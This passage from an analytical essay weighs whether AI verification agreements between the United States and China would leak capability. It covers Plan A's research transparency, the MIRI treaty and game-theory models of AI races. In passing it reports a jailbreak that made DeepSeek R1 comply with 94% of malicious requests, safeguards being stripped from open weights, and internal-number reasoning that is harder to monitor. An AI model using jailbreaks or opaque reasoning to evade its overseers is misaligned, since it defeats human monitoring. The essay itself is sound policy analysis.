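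Anthropic also worries about who would end up with the capability. By 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. In CAISI's tests, a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's R1-0528 model to comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies have often published their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. The Chinese government could also use strong AI for repression, which has so far depended on people willing to carry it out.

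These arguments are strongest for a transfer of general capability. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had been the first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government would have had first use of its hacking ability. A stolen near-frontier inspector could have a similar effect. The arguments are weaker for know-how about testing, because if Chinese companies test their models too little, teaching them to test better should make everyone safer.

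In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding writes that he is not convinced a large American lead in AI produces safer outcomes. He argues that tighter chip controls, Anthropic's main way of getting that lead, would undermine cooperation on safety, especially if governments later want to use features built into the chips to verify agreements. He also thinks it is a big leap to conclude that authoritarian repression would take hold around the world if China kept pace in AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that treating AI as a contest for dominance makes conflict between the United States and China more likely, possibly over Taiwan.

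Some American policy proposals, such as Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend both extending the US lead to gain time and leverage, and developing technology to verify agreements between parties that distrust each other. These aims conflict if the agreement needs a strong inspector, because a longer lead makes it harder for the parties to agree on such an inspector.

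### Giving up the lead to stop the race

In their draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accept that verification would leak some secrets and that the United States would lose its lead. They think continuing the race would be worse. If the winner is likely to lose control of the resulting AI, a lead mostly determines which country causes the disaster.

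This argument applies even if a government thinks catastrophe is unlikely. A government that considers an AI catastrophe a hundred times worse than losing its lead should give up the lead for any treaty that cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. It has no reason to give up any of its lead if it considers the danger negligible or doubts that the treaty would reduce it.

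A halt would also make a transfer less useful to the lagging party, which could run a leaked model but could not lawfully use it to train a better one. The leaked model might still be good at hacking.

The strictest agreements may need the least capable inspectors. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, which compares several ways of opening up AI research, includes a ban on all AI research that uses large amounts of computing power. Governments could enforce this ban without reading anyone's code, and it would leave few new algorithms to leak. The MIRI treaty is harder to check because it restricts some kinds of research as well as large training runs.

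### The case for a smaller gap

Other writers would welcome much of the transfer. In July 2026, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what it thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040, instead of the 2030 that the group would otherwise expect. The plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the scenario, the two governments would move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both could audit, then set a limit on capability and raise it together.

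The most unusual part of Plan A is "total research transparency", under which nearly all code, research documents and experiments would be public. The weights and some of the data would stay inside the data centers, where even the companies' own researchers couldn't see them. Members of the public could buy computing time there to run experiments, or ask an AI to search the internal records and write a report. The plan therefore includes something like a shared inspector that works for everyone, and its designers want the know-how to spread.

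The main reason for openness under the transparency plan is to improve public decisions about AI, because outside experts could check the companies' safety claims. Openness should also weaken the motive to race, because a better algorithm gives a company no advantage over competitors if everyone sees it immediately. One example in the plan is models that reason in internal numbers instead of readable words. These might perform better but would be harder to monitor, and a company has less reason to develop them if it would immediately have to share the gain. According to the plan, helping lagging companies catch up is also a benefit in itself, because a world with many companies at the frontier is less likely to end in dictatorship or rule by a few.

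The effect on the race may be weaker than this suggests. A company that thinks of an improvement first can still use it first, and researchers may prefer to work where they can publish. A reader commenting online on AI Futures Project's announcement reported that Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, had agreed that regulation, more than transparency, would have to slow algorithmic progress.

Openness would also help anyone running a secret project that violates the agreement. The transparency plan gives very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements.

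| Arrangement | What leaves the research data centers | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Edited reports, and researchers who come and go | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models only, with researchers and auditors living on site | 14% |

Suppose better algorithms make training ten times more efficient during the agreement, and the percentages are shares of that improvement on a logarithmic scale. A secret project would then train about 4.7 times more efficiently under total transparency, and 1.4 times under algorithmic security. A defender of the plan, replying on LessWrong's copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, estimates that such a project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading laboratories had before the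 deal. On these figures, the shortage of chips would hold the project back more than secrecy would. But the figures are guesses, and the plan's designers say they are not security experts.

Even Plan A treats some transfers as harmful. It calls for weights to be secure against the most capable states, because a leak would speed up secret projects and make misuse easier. One protection is to limit the data leaving a research center to about a megabyte per second. At that speed, the 812 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take just over nine days to get out, so the limit would work only for much larger models or with close checks on what leaves. By the same reasoning, the lagging party should be allowed to use a shared inspector and learn from it, but not to take a copy.

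Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation nonprofit METR supports this kind of openness in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. When METR prepared a report on the risk of AI companies losing control of their models, it had to show in advance that each question was clearly connected to that risk, and it could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door, without having the blueprints.

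An AI inspector limited to agreed questions would have the same problem, because nobody can ask about a danger they haven't thought of. Narrow answers protect the leader's secrets but make unexpected dangers harder to find. Cotra concedes that full openness would require the United States to give up a huge part of its lead, and expects the world to settle for more limited outside audits.

A 2025 proposal in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, would go further by having the United States and China set up a joint laboratory. If the best models came from there, neither country would be ahead of the inspector or behind it. The two governments would still have to look for secret projects elsewhere. The United States would probably contribute more know-how at first, and if the laboratory closed, both countries' researchers would take home everything they had learned.

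### Whether the two governments would agree

Friedman's main objection to Plan A, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that it may offer China the very things the United States would want to bargain with. China would get access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. These are the terms Washington would be most likely to reject. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Friedman concludes that better verification can't produce an agreement if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. Plan A's own estimate of its chance of happening is only 3% to 15%.

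thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, accepts that there may be no terms both governments would sign, since China seems unwilling to settle for second place. But peace treaties have often included concessions that looked impossible until shortly before the signing, and during the Covid pandemic governments did things that had seemed unthinkable a few months earlier. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that Washington could never agree. It doesn't show that Washington would be wise to, and a government that changes its mind in a crisis can change it back afterwards.

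It is also unclear whether China would want the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries, and might not see a lag of about eight months in AI as a threat to its future. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, AI Futures Project's reply to a critic at Google DeepMind, predicts that China will recognize the threat as AI becomes more capable and the United States stays ahead. In a comment on the first article, one of the plan's authors wrote that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal but the United States would have more, because the party falling behind generally wants one most.

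If that is right, a transfer of capability also changes each side's interest in an agreement. As the gap closes, the leader has less to lose from an agreement, but the lagging party may no longer think it needs one once it has caught up.

### What mathematical models of races predict

Several researchers have used game theory to study how a lead affects caution. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which slows it down by the same amount. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Enmity, $e$, measures how much a team hates losing. At 0, it doesn't mind a rival winning safely, and at 1, it finds that as bad as a disaster. If the teams know each other's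 capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by $\Delta$, the leader chooses the safety level

$$s = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

With a lead of 0.6 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. A transfer that cuts the lead to 0.3 raises the chance to 70%. If the agreement also halves the enmity, the chance falls back to 40%. In this model, a smaller lead is harmful unless the parties also become less hostile.

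Knowledge of capabilities can be harmful too. If two completely hostile teams are each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, and neither knows any capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance averages 67%, because a leader that finds its rival close behind cuts back on safety.

Ding quotes a passage from this study to support his doubts about a large lead, but the passage is about adding more teams when each knows only its own capability. The version in which capabilities are public supports Anthropic's position. However, each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, so teams cannot maintain an agreement by monitoring rivals and responding to breaches. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also study how differences in capability and incomplete information about rivals affect investment in safety during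 a race.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the competitors react. Two companies continually choose how fast to develop AI, and safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$, which is a fraction of the maximum development speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety research. A company's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ as its own capability rises and shrink at rate $\beta$ as its rival's rises. If $\lambda$ is the effective risk of disaster from racing, two outcomes can be stable, meaning that neither company gains by changing course alone:

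$$\text{keeping pace with safety: } \lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta), \qquad \text{racing: } \lambda \le (1-g)\,\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, racing is the only stable outcome if the risk is below 0.5, and it is no longer stable if the risk is above 1. Between those values, either outcome is possible, so the result depends on what each company expects the other to do.

When the companies keep pace with safety research, the one behind develops at full speed while the leader holds back until its rival catches up, and then they advance together. In this case, the closing gap is part of how restraint begins. But a leader already far ahead of safety research may prefer to keep racing. The model also doesn't let one company give capability to the other, so it doesn't show whether a transfer would help.

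Restraint is harder to sustain when companies hide new models for a while before releasing them, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of risk, restraint may last only if this delay is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk, the longest delay that still sustains restraint is about seven times as long at a risk of 0.9 as at 0.6. An inspector that reveals unreleased models shortens the delay, and that benefit could outweigh the harm from some capability transfer.

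Faster detection does not always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can stop permanently, each unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If trust is low enough, they race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, immediate stopping can also be stable, but somewhat faster detection can make it unstable, because a company that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped can wait for the rival to stop first. When detection becomes fast enough, immediate stopping is stable again.

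The models' results about information differ mainly because the information is put to different uses in them. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader uses it to work out how little safety it can get away with. In the newer models, companies can use it to reward restraint and respond to cheating. An inspector working under an agreement would provide information for rewarding restraint and responding to cheating, but if the agreement collapsed, a leader could use the same information to decide how far to cut safety.

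### Margins, equality and broken agreements

Anthropic's case depends on whether the leader would use its lead for safety. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. The United States led by about seven months, but neither company could pause that long without losing its own lead, because each had American competitors much closer behind. A national lead allows time for caution only if the government also restrains its own companies. If it did, a transfer would shorten that time. A country that gave away three months of a seven-month lead could pause for only four months before its rival caught up.

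People also disagree about whether near-equality calms a race or intensifies it. A country that is almost level with its rival has less reason to fear domination, but a better chance of winning. The close race of 2026 is poor evidence about what would happen under an agreement. Chinese companies have stayed close partly through distillation, which gives neither government a view into the other's laboratories or any promise of restraint. If the gap closed under inspection, both governments would have that view and that promise, and they might behave differently.

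The leader's biggest risk is that the agreement fails after the rival has gained the capability. Friedman cites Plan A, which estimates a roughly 48% chance that its own deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Astral Codex Ten mentions the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. The damage would depend on what the rival had gained. A copied inspector might be obsolete within months, whereas years of shared research could leave the parties almost level when they started racing again.

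Plan A tries to deter a breach by placing Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each country could destroy the other's. Friedman objects that this could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that while radar can detect a missile launch, experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. It also criticizes the plan for having no procedure to settle disputes before either side destroys the other's data centers. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either government could reverse. This approach would suit chip counts and incident hotlines, but a government can cancel an inspection far more easily than it can take back what its rival has learned from the inspector.
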